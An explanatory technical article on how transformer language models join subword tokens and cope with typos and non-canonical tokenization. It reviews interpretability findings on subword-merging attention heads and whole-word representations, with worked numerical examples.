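# Attention heads that merge subwords and attend to broad context, and how language models cope with noisy text

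## How a model reads a word that has been cut into pieces

A large language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word (a subword) or a single character. Common words are usually one token, but rare words, names and misspellings are usually split into several, which the network must combine to treat them as one word.

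Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which components called attention heads copy information from one place in the text to another. Researchers have found heads that join the pieces of a split word and other heads that draw on a wide stretch of the surrounding text. Both kinds are relevant to how models cope with split, misspelt and scrambled words, and where they fail.

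### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically used a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled any word outside it poorly. Byte-pair encoding builds a more flexible list from training text. It starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the count and merge a preset number of times, never joining symbols across a word boundary. The final vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge.

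Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure attaches "r" to an end-of-word marker, joins "l" and "o", adds "w" to make "low", and then makes a word-ending "er". To encode a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. "Lower", which is not in the dictionary, becomes "low" plus "er".

Whether a word ends up as a single piece depends on how often it occurs. The letter pairs in a common word occur so often that merging continues until the word is whole. In a rare word, the longer pairs never become the most frequent before the merges run out, so the word stays split into shorter pieces that it shares with other words. These pieces need not follow grammatical boundaries. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may be split into "un",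 "h" and "appiness".

Because the merges run in a fixed order, the same text always produces the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually permits other splits, called non-canonical, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. For example, the word "cat" with the space before it can be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The number of non-canonical splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and training normally includes none of them.

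### One typo and three kinds of noise

One extra letter can give a word completely different tokens. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is one token. Adding an "e" makes it "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The two spellings look almost alike to a human reader, but the model receives tokens as index numbers, and the numbers for "you" and "neg" have no visible connection to the number for "young".

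The typo changes both the letters and the split. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues also gave their models the correct spelling cut into "y" and "oung", which has as many tokens as the typo but the right letters. If a component responds to "you" and "neg" but not to "y" and "oung", the extra token alone cannot explain the response. However, the two splits match only in their number of tokens. Where a word had several splits of the right length, the researchers picked one at random.

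Splitting correct text into different tokens is the mildest kind of noise, since every letter is still there in the right order. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using randomly chosen non-canonical splits. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports large differences in robustness between languages, models and tasks. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which each character is a separate token.

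A misspelling is harder because the letters are wrong. Someone has inserted, deleted, replaced or reordered characters, and nothing in "youneg" shows that the "e" is extra. The error usually also changes how the word is split.

Scrambling shuffles a word's letters but keeps them all, as in "yonug". People read such text surprisingly well, an ability called typoglycemia. According to research reviewed in *Word Form Matters* (2025), recognition stays stable as long as the first and last letters remain in place. Scrambling and misspelling differ in degree. Kaplan and colleagues count a swap of two neighbouring letters as a typo, while typoglycemia experiments may rearrange all the letters between the first and last.

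### What an attention head calculates

The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers called an embedding. After that, only attention heads carry information between token positions, so the model needs them to combine "you" and "neg".

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the values are the content that the head copies. To calculate its output at one position, the head takes that position's query and forms its dot product with the key of every available position (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up). It divides each result by the square root of the key's length, *d*, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights,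 which are all positive and sum to 1:

weight on position *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*) over all available positions *m*

The head's result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In this example with invented numbers, a head works at the position of "neg" in the three tokens "a", "you" and "neg". Its query is (2, 1, 0, 0), so *d* is 4 and the head divides by 2. The values have only two entries, to keep the sum short.

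| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| "you" | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 4) |
| "neg" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 0) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is roughly (0.6, 2.7). Two thirds of the weight is on "you", so the position of "neg" now holds information about the piece before it.

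A head with standard softmax gives at least a little weight to every position it can reach, because an exponential is never zero, as Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) point out in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*. Whether a head is focused or broad is therefore a matter of degree, so researchers need a numerical measure of spread to compare heads.

### The residual stream and the last piece of a word

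The head multiplies its result by one more learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

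In most models, the heads add their contributions first and an MLP layer follows, though papers usually count the two together as one layer. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a common interpretation in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the content to add when a pattern is present. On this interpretation, heads could bring the pieces of a word to one position and the MLP layer could then respond to the combination. Experiments on detokenization (the rebuilding of a word-level representation inside the model) have tested this idea.

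Papers number layers differently. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) counts from zero, so its Layer 1 is the second of the 32 layers in Llama 2-7B. Other papers count from one, and Tsuji and colleagues give depth as a fraction of the network to compare models of different sizes. Layer numbers in the following sections start from zero unless stated otherwise.

GPT-style models work strictly from left to right. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones, whatever the input. In "unhappiness", the position of "un" has no access to the rest of the word, the position of "h" has access only to "un" and itself, and only the position of "appiness" has access to all three pieces. Many experiments examine the last piece because it is the first place where the model can represent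 the full word. Likewise, only the final position in a prompt has access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this property to decide where to look for computations that depend on the whole input.

The translation models that Correia and colleagues studied differ in their encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. Every position in the encoder can draw on the entire sentence, so any piece of a word can collect information from the other pieces.

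### Recovery from the pieces and from the context

Tsuji and colleagues gave their models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined, here "cygnet". With a typo, the definition might begin "a youneg". A model can use two sources to recover the intended word, which Tsuji and colleagues call local and global context. Local context is the word's own pieces, "you" and "neg", which still contain every letter of "young" in the right order, with a stray "e" before the "g". Global context is the surrounding text, which limits the words that would make sense there.

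There is some evidence that a model can often recognize a split word from its pieces alone, at least when the spelling is correct. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's internal state matched the original word only slightly less often when they presented the split word without its preceding text. In the studies that *Word Form Matters* reviews, human readers also rely on the form of a word, and a helpful context speeds up recognition further.

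Unlike a person, a left-to-right model cannot look ahead for help with a damaged word. In "a youneg swan", the most useful clue, "swan", comes after the damaged word, so attention heads at "neg" cannot use it. The model can use "swan" to interpret the damaged word only at a later position that draws on both words.

The two sources are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Before the first layer, the position of "you" holds only information about that token and, in some models, its place in the sequence. After a layer or two, it also holds whatever the heads have copied there from earlier text. A middle-layer head that reads "you" from the position of "neg" may therefore pass on context along with the piece itself. Tests on isolated words avoid this problem, but they cannot show how much context helps.

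### Testing what a component does

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring what the model loses. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. A component may have been in use even if the loss is small, because backup heads sometimes become active when another head fails. In one study they cite, this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

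Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a state from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that state carried enough information to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching from a clean run into a damaged one shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, which is a separate finding from what is necessary to maintain it, shown by patching in the opposite direction.

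The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of tokens, as if that layer were the last. The standard version is suited to the model's next prediction, so Kaplan and colleagues compare the stream with the input embeddings instead to find which word a position currently represents. Information may be present even when the logit lens does not reveal it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a trained version of the method succeeds.

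A high attention weight is weak evidence that a head matters, although looking at the weights is much quicker. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. The three-token example shows part of the reason. If the value for "you" were (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 4), its attention weight would still be 0.67, but the head's result would be about (0.6, 0.07), nearly all of it from the other two tokens. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) uses this effect to explain an earlier finding that the language model BERT gives separator tokens very large weights, although changing those weights does not affect its predictions.

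Direction matters too, because vectors can cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply the attention weight by the relative size of the value vector and by the cosine of its angle to the output. By this measure, leaving out the final matrix in the toy example, "you" contributes about 95% of the original result and about 1% of the altered one, though its attention weight is the same in both. In tests on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they removed the tokens that each of four measures ranked highest or lowest and recorded the effect on the models' predictions. Raw attention weights were the least reliable guide. Even a better measure describes only what enters the residual stream, and later layers may not use it or may cancel it. Showing that a head helps to read a damaged word therefore still takes an ablation or a patching experiment.

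## How heads that join the pieces of a word were found

In 2019, researchers first described a head that joins the pieces of a split word, as a by-product of work on a replacement for softmax. Later studies found similar heads in language models that process text only from left to right. Each study identified the heads with a different method, and the methods support different conclusions.

### Attention with exact zeros

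Correia and colleagues replaced softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, with α-entmax, a family of functions with an adjustable parameter α. Given a list of scores *z*, α-entmax returns the weights *p* (non-negative and summing to 1) that maximize

*p* · *z* + H(*p*), where H(*p*) = the sum of (*p*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ^α) ÷ (α(α − 1)) over all positions *j*

The product *p* · *z* is largest when all the weight is on the highest score. H, a measure of spread called the Tsallis entropy, is largest when all positions have equal weight. The parameter α determines how the two trade off. For α above 1, the solution has a simple form:

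weight on position *j* = max((α − 1)*z*ⱼ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. Any position whose scaled score is below τ gets a weight of exactly zero. At α = 1 the function is softmax, and at α = 2 it is an earlier function called sparsemax.

The scores for "a", "you" and "neg" in the earlier example were 0, 2 and 1. With α = 1.5, the formula first halves them to 0, 1 and 0.5. The threshold that works is about 0.089, and subtracting it leaves −0.089, 0.911 and 0.411. The negative number becomes zero, and squaring the other two gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17. Higher values of α concentrate the weight further:

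| Token | Score | Softmax (α = 1) | α = 1.5 | α = 1.91 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "you" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1 |
| "neg" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |

Different heads might need different amounts of focus, so Correia and colleagues let the model learn a separate α for each one. They set α = 1 + sigmoid(*a*), where *a* is a trainable number, which keeps α between 1 and 2. They also worked out how the attention weights change with α, so that the usual training procedure could adjust α along with everything else. Their translation models had six layers, with eight heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention (within the source sentence, within the translation, and from the translation to the source), so learning α for every head added only 144 numbers to the model.

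Most values of α fell early in training, which moved the heads closer to softmax. After about a thousand steps, some rose again. The α of one head in the second encoder layer dropped to about 1.3 and later rose to nearly 2, making that head one of the sparsest in the model. By the end of training, the encoder heads had formed two groups, one with α near 2 and the other with α between 1 (softmax) and 1.5, so some heads stayed broad although they could have become sparse.

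The change did not harm translation. On English to German, the largest of the four datasets, at 4.5 million sentence pairs, the model with learned α scored 26.93 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 26.02 for the softmax model. Training ran at about 75% of the softmax model's speed.

### The BPE-merging head

Correia and colleagues examined one head in the first encoder layer of the English–German model because its α was unusually high, at 1.91. At most positions the head put nearly all its weight on the current token, but when that token was part of a split or hyphenated word, it often spread its weight over two or three neighbouring tokens of the same word. They called it a BPE-merging head, after byte-pair encoding, and suggested that combining the pieces early helps the higher layers.

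On average, 99.09% of this head's attention stayed inside the current word, more than for any other head in any of their models. But the current token counts as part of its own word, so a high percentage doesn't by itself show that a head merges subwords. A head that attended only to its own position would score 100%.

Correia and colleagues also used a merging score that avoids most of this problem. For each piece of a split or hyphenated word, they added up the weight it placed on the word's other pieces, and they took the largest sum as the word's score. In the softmax column above, "neg" places 0.67 on "you", so "youneg" scores 0.67, or more if "you" places a larger weight on "neg", which is possible in an encoder. For a word with a single token, the score is the weight the token places on itself. A good merging head must therefore connect the pieces of split words and keep single-token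 words attending to themselves.

Two heads in the model with learned α scored 88.5% and 89.8%. In a model with α fixed at 1.5 for every head, the best two scored 83.3% and 85.6%. No head in the softmax model scored above 80%.

The softmax model may still have had a merging head. In the table, the same underlying scores give "you" a weight of 0.67 with softmax and 0.96 with α = 1.91, so part of the difference could come from the function itself. But softmax heads can learn very sharp attention when training favours it. The softmax model had three heads that concentrated on the previous token, with a median weight of 93.5% on it. Most likely, the softmax model either merged subwords less cleanly or divided the merging among several heads. The merging score also counts whole words, for which a head scores well if the token simply attends to itself, and the published figures do not separate whole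 words from split ones.

Correia and colleagues did not switch the head off, so the idea that higher layers depend on it was a guess. They found it in a translation encoder, where the first piece of a word can attend to the last. Their work did not show whether a left-to-right language model with ordinary softmax would develop the same kind of head.

### Measuring influence in Llama 2

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) searched Llama 2-7B for heads that join the pieces of a word. They measured how much each contribution matters to the vector it helps form, rather than relying on attention weights.

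Ferrando and Voita divide each head's output into a separate vector for every position it draws on, equal to the attention weight times the transformed content of that position. They compare each of these vectors, and the one already in the residual stream, with the total. If *y* is the total and *z*ⱼ is one of the vectors in the sum, then

proximity(*z*ⱼ, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*z*ⱼ − *y*‖, 0)

importance(*z*ⱼ, *y*) = proximity(*z*ⱼ, *y*) ÷ the sum of the proximities of all the vectors

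The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector gets a large share of the importance if it is close to the total, and none if its distance from the total is greater than the total's length.

Suppose the position of "neg" already holds (3, 1), and a head adds (1, 2) from "you" and (0, −1) from "a". The total is (4, 2), which has a length of 6. The distances from the three vectors to the total are 2, 3 and 7, so the proximities are 4, 3 and 0. The existing content therefore has 57% of the importance, the contribution from "you" 43%, and the contribution from "a" none.

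To explain a single prediction, the method starts at the final vector and works backwards through the network, keeping only contributions above a chosen threshold. The remaining paths are the information flow routes of the title. To survey the model more broadly, Ferrando and Voita recorded the importance of every head and feed-forward layer on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web text. They then made a two-dimensional map in which two token positions lie close together if the same components mattered at both. First pieces of words and later pieces fell into clearly different areas. Some components evidently behaved differently after a word's first piece, and the researchers suspected that heads that merge subwords were responsible.

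### The test for a subword-merging head

Ferrando and Voita's definition has two conditions:

- In at least 70% of cases, when the current token is a later piece of a word, more than half of the head's influence comes from earlier pieces of the same word.
- In at least 70% of cases, when the current token is the first piece of a word, the head's total influence is no more than 0.005%.

They also exclude previous-token heads, which they define as heads that draw more than half of their influence from the immediately preceding token in at least 70% of cases.

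The exclusion is needed because the two kinds of head often behave identically. In a two-piece word, the earlier piece is also the previous token. The difference is easier to see in "her unhappiness", if it is split into "her", "un", "h" and "appiness". The numbers in this table are invented. "Total influence" is the head's share of everything that forms the vector at a given position, and the "source" columns show where the head's own contribution comes from.

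| Current token | Merging head: total influence | Merging head: source | Previous-token head: total influence | Previous-token head: source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "un" | 0.003% | negligible | 2% | 90% "her" |
| "h" | 3% | 85% "un" | 2% | 90% "un" |
| "appiness" | 4% | 50% "un", 30% "h" | 2% | 90% "h" |

The merging head and the previous-token head both pass at "h" and "appiness". Earlier pieces of the word account for 85% and 80% of the merging head's influence at these positions, and for 90% of the previous-token head's influence at both. Only the merging head passes at "un", where it adds almost nothing because the word has no earlier piece. The previous-token head copies from "her" as it would from any other token, and its total influence of 2% is far above the limit. A head has to behave like the merging head on most words in the sample.

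A softmax head's weights must sum to 1, but the head can still add almost nothing. The simplest way is to put the weight on a position with very little to copy, such as the start of the text. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in GPT-2-medium, where the value vector of the start-of-text token is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. When given a whole word, the translation head that Correia and colleagues found instead attends to the word itself.

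Several heads in Llama 2-7B met the definition. They are in the lower layers and are among the most important heads in their layers, judged by how often they contribute more than 1% at a position. Previous-token heads ranked even higher, and almost all were by far the most important in their layers. Ferrando and Voita also report that the merging heads matter only for later pieces, but this partly repeats the definition, which admits only heads with almost no influence on first pieces. The more informative finding is that a general language model has heads this selective and that they contribute so often in the early layers.

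### What attribution leaves out

Methods that assign credit this way, without changing the model, are called attribution methods. Ferrando and Voita argue that attribution has advantages over activation patching. It needs only one run of the model, and in a comparison on 50 examples it took 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes. Backup heads also cannot distort the result, because attribution removes nothing for them to replace.

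They also object that which heads seem important under patching depends on the pair of inputs a researcher chooses. In one well-known experiment, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number higher than 32. The original study used sentences whose starting year ended in "01" as the control. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important in both kinds of sentence, presumably because the model still has to choose a higher number after "01". When they used "00" instead, the heads for comparing numbers became less important.

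Still, attribution cannot show that the model needs a head, because later layers may not use what the head adds, and a small contribution can have a large effect if those layers are sensitive to it. The calculation also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it measures what a head copies but not what made it attend to those positions. Ferrando and Voita's results therefore show that merging heads supply much of the content at later pieces of a word, but not that the model would misread the word without them.

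### The subjoiner head in Pythia

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones and checked how often the model's top prediction stayed the same. Changes in the middle of the network did little harm, but removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. They proposed that language models work in four stages, beginning with detokenization, and looked for heads in the early layers that might carry out this first stage.

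The researchers built two sets of inputs, each 16 tokens long. In one set, the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "shenanigans", "refurbishments", "circumnavigate" or the French "parfaitement" ("perfectly"). The control inputs did not end in a multi-token word. The researchers then compared how strongly the final token attended to each earlier token.

Lad and colleagues call layer 2, head 5 of Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, a subjoiner head. When the input ended in a four-token word, the word's final piece attended most strongly to its first piece and progressively less to later ones. The control inputs did not produce this pattern.

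Using a four-token word helps distinguish attention to the start of the word from attention to the previous token. At the end of "shenanigans", a previous-token head would put most of its weight on the third piece, while this head attends most to the first, three positions back. A tendency to attend to nearby tokens cannot explain that either, although Lad and colleagues did find such a tendency in early layers generally, which weakened with depth.

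The control doesn't rule out that the head responds to any run of word fragments, whether or not they spell a word. Fragments are a different kind of token from whole words, and in most tokenizers the later pieces of a word lack the space that marks a new word. A control with four fragments from four different words would have tested this explanation. Ferrando and Voita's definition has the same limitation, since all their later pieces come from real words.

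Lad and colleagues write that heads like this one "contribute solely to the construction" of multi-token words, but an attention map cannot establish that. The deletion experiments do not establish it either, because removing a layer removes all of its heads and its MLP at once. Elsewhere they more carefully describe the head as one of many possible mechanisms.

### Which pieces belong together

Kamoda and colleagues provide some evidence that, at least in GPT-2, a head's response depends on which fragments it is given, not just on whether they are fragments. They found the heads using only the model's weights, without running it on any text.

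This is possible because the first layer of GPT-2 receives something very simple: the embedding of a token plus a learned vector for its position. An attention score compares two such sums, so multiplying it out gives separate terms. One compares the two tokens regardless of where they are, and another compares the two positions regardless of which tokens are there. The remaining four are two mixed terms and two that depend only on the earlier token or its position. The term that compares tokens is

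affinity(*i*, *j*) = *e*ᵢ W *e*ⱼ ÷ (σᵢσⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the two σ values come from the model's normalization step. A high affinity means the head tends to attend from one token to the other wherever they occur.

Kamoda and colleagues calculated the affinity of "iens", the second piece of "sapiens", with all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest, followed by "Al", which makes "Aliens". Head 4 connected "tarian" most strongly to "Liber", as in "Libertarian".

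They then checked every head against a large collection of web text. For each token, they measured how well a head's affinities picked out the tokens that commonly come just before it. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88, followed by head 11 with 0.81 and head 6 with 0.79. Head 1 scored only 0.40 because its affinity is highest between identical tokens, which doesn't help join "iens" to "sap".

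The position terms in GPT-2's attention calculation favour nearby tokens, whatever the tokens are, and head 7 also showed this preference on real text. An attention map would show only the combined effect of position and token identity, but the weights show that head 7 responds both to tokens that belong together and to nearby tokens.

Head 7, however, seems to connect tokens that often occur side by side, including but not limited to the pieces of a word. For "Jackson", its strongest affinities are with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". It might well fail Ferrando and Voita's test, which requires a head to be almost inactive at the start of a new word such as "Jackson". Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their account. Single-token words need no joining, so something should turn off the attention to nearby tokens for these words, but the researchers did not find this mechanism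 in the weights.

Their results also show that GPT-2 can already connect word pieces in its first layer. This complicates the idea that detokenization begins after that layer, which Lad and colleagues treat as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. The models may differ, since Busigin and Pinter found no sign in Llama 2-7B that information from an earlier piece reaches the last one before the second layer.

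### Newer models and other languages

The *Primer* by Ferrando and colleagues lists "subword joiner heads" as an established type, first found in translation encoders and later in large language models. The direct evidence is narrower, coming mostly from English text. The translation encoder was reading English, and most of the Pythia examples are English. Ferrando and Voita used Russian, Italian and Spanish text only to look for heads that specialize in a language or subject. They found heads that were active mainly on non-English text, but did not test whether any of these join word pieces. Languages that build long words from many parts would be a harder test, since their words often have more pieces.

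The evidence across models is better. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models from eight families, again only in English, and in all of them attention carries information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece. In Llama 2-7B, they traced most of this effect to three heads in the second layer.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into many simple components and lists the ones that align best with each head. For one head in layer 1, the components that select what it reads include one for punctuation, one that separates function words from content words, and one for word prefixes and partial words. A head that handles word pieces may therefore do several other things as well, which a label based on a single behaviour, such as "subword-merging head", can hide. Ferrando and Voita's rule about first pieces guards against this better than an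 attention map does. *Tracing Typos in LLMs* went further by ablating heads in a model that corrects misspelt words, and found that without wider context most of the correction depended on a single subword-merging head.

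## Whole-word representations at the last piece of a word

Merging heads copy information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. Kaplan and colleagues studied what the model then represents at that position. They proposed that a language model has an inner lexicon, a stock of words it can represent as single units, and that this lexicon is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 2-7B and found similar trends when they repeated several on Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B.

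### Telling words from nonwords

If a model has such a lexicon, its internal state should differ between a real word and a meaningless string of pieces. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 words from a collection of books that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces each. They made nonwords such as "quadruropic" and "nonwith" by shuffling the pieces between words while keeping each piece in its usual place, so the "ing" from "directing" still came at the end.

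They then classified each item as a word or nonword by comparing the vector at its last piece with the four most similar vectors from labelled items. Accuracy was little better than guessing in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

The classifier might only be detecting pieces that often occur together, whether or not they complete a word. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of words with three or more pieces. Those pieces also often occur together, but accuracy reached only 61%, so most of the signal appears once the word is complete. The comparison is slightly uneven, because in a three-piece word the second-to-last piece has one piece before it and the last has two.

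The classifier mistook "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "quadruropic" for a word, which suggests that rare words may be missing from the lexicon and that nonwords can pass as words if they closely resemble them. The test is correlational, so it shows that the vectors for words and nonwords differ, but not that the model uses the difference.

### Recovering split and misspelt words

A stricter test is whether the last piece represents the right word. This is easiest to check for words that are normally a single token, because each has its own embedding to compare against. Kaplan and colleagues split such words at random into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave the model the 100 preceding tokens as context. At each layer, they counted a success if the original word's embedding was the closest match to the last piece's representation in a vocabulary of about 32,000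 tokens.

The success rate passed 80% at layer 15 and fell in later layers, possibly because the position begins to represent the model's prediction of the next token. 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer.

The researchers then repeated the test with typos, which they made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. The tokenizer splits "develpoment" into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", and "develfopment" into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". The success rate peaked at about 40%, half the rate for correctly spelt words, and 66% of the misspelt words matched in at least one layer.

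The fall suggests that, in noisy text, unfamiliar pieces are a much smaller problem than wrong letters. A model can be good at recognising correctly spelt words that are split in unusual ways and still fail to recognise many misspelt ones. For about a third of the misspelt words, the last piece did not match the intended word at any layer, so the model would have to rely on other clues, such as later context, or do without the word.

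Some of the fall may have other causes. The typos split words differently from the random cuts, and the two tests did not match words by their number of pieces, as Tsuji and colleagues later did. A failure also doesn't prove that the meaning was lost, because the closest embedding might belong to a related word, such as "develop", which would still be useful to later layers.

### Words that the tokenizer always splits

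A word such as "unhappiness" has no embedding of its own, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method in which the model interprets one of its own internal vectors. They ran the model on normal text and saved the vector at the word's last piece. They then ran it on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing the embedding of X with the saved vector. The test succeeded if the model wrote out all the pieces of the original word.

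With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words correctly, although it had never been trained on such inputs. It could not repeat 22.6% of the words using vectors from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon. It may also be that the model represented these words but could not read the vectors in this unusual setting, in which case the lexicon is larger than the test indicates.

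These words peaked at layers 5 to 7 and the artificially split ones at layer 15, but this does not show that the model assembles natural words sooner. The test used on the split words requires a close match to one particular embedding, while Patchscopes passes the vector through the whole network, which may be able to decode a less complete representation of the word.

Patchscopes intervenes in the model only during the second run, so it shows that the vector contains enough information to reproduce the word, but not that the model used this information when reading the original text. It is still important evidence because the patching experiments by Busigin and Pinter cannot test words that the tokenizer always splits, as they need a single-token version of each word for comparison.

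Kaplan and colleagues also tried using the vectors as new vocabulary entries. They took each word's vector from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes succeeded, converted it into an embedding, and briefly trained a small correction while the rest of the model stayed fixed. On English Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% when the new embeddings were averages of the pieces' embeddings. In Arabic, the converted vectors gave 53.2% and the averages 21.1%. The vector at the last piece therefore contains considerable information that an average of the pieces' embeddings lacks.

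In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) extended the Patchscopes test to parts of words, using newer models and fourteen languages. They found that models often build up a word from its beginning, so positions before the last piece may hold a partly assembled version. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could produce "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the vector at "la" in the fifth. The researchers saw the same pattern in languages from English to Gujarati.

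### The earlier pieces fade

Once the last piece represents the whole word, the model should need to attend less to the earlier pieces. For 5,571 two-piece words, Kaplan and colleagues averaged the attention weight from the second piece to the first in each layer. As a control, they measured how much single-token words attended to the token before them, which belongs to a different word.

In layers 1 and 2, the second piece of a split word attended to the first much more strongly than single-token words attended to their neighbours. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less strongly than the single-token words did, and its attention to the first piece fell by as much as 90% from the early peak. Words with three or four pieces showed a similar pattern. The difference was less consistent in later layers, and split words again had the higher attention weights in six of them.

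The result is consistent with the model moving information from the earlier pieces to the last piece early on, then using the earlier pieces little. Attention weights alone cannot confirm this, and an average over a whole layer can hide a single head that behaves differently. As with the subjoiner head in Pythia, the control does not rule out a response to word fragments in general.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, expected the vector at a word's last piece to contain a record of the earlier pieces. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the current token or a nearby one from the vector at one position. For example, one probe might identify the current token from its vector at layer 5, and another might identify the previous token from the same vector.

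Feucht and colleagues instead found that, in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply over the early layers at the last piece of a word, both for the preceding tokens and for the last piece itself. They report that the information becomes less recoverable around layer 10. Names made of several tokens, such as "Star Wars", showed the same effect at their last token. Other tokens did not, and the drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name. This is evidence against the explanation that the probes had seen too few names in training, since that should have lowered accuracy throughout the name.

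Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for whether a model treats a sequence of *n* tokens as a unit. They recorded how far the probes' probability for each correct token dropped between layers 1 and 9:

score = (drop for the last token at its own position + drops for earlier tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens before the sequence) ÷ (1 + 2*n*)

The second and third terms cover the two tokens before each position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". At the position of "rolling", the probability for "rolling" drops by 0.6 and the probability for "pat" by 0.5. The drops for tokens before the word add up to 0.1. The score is (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.2. The subtraction lowers the score of a sequence that starts partway through a word.

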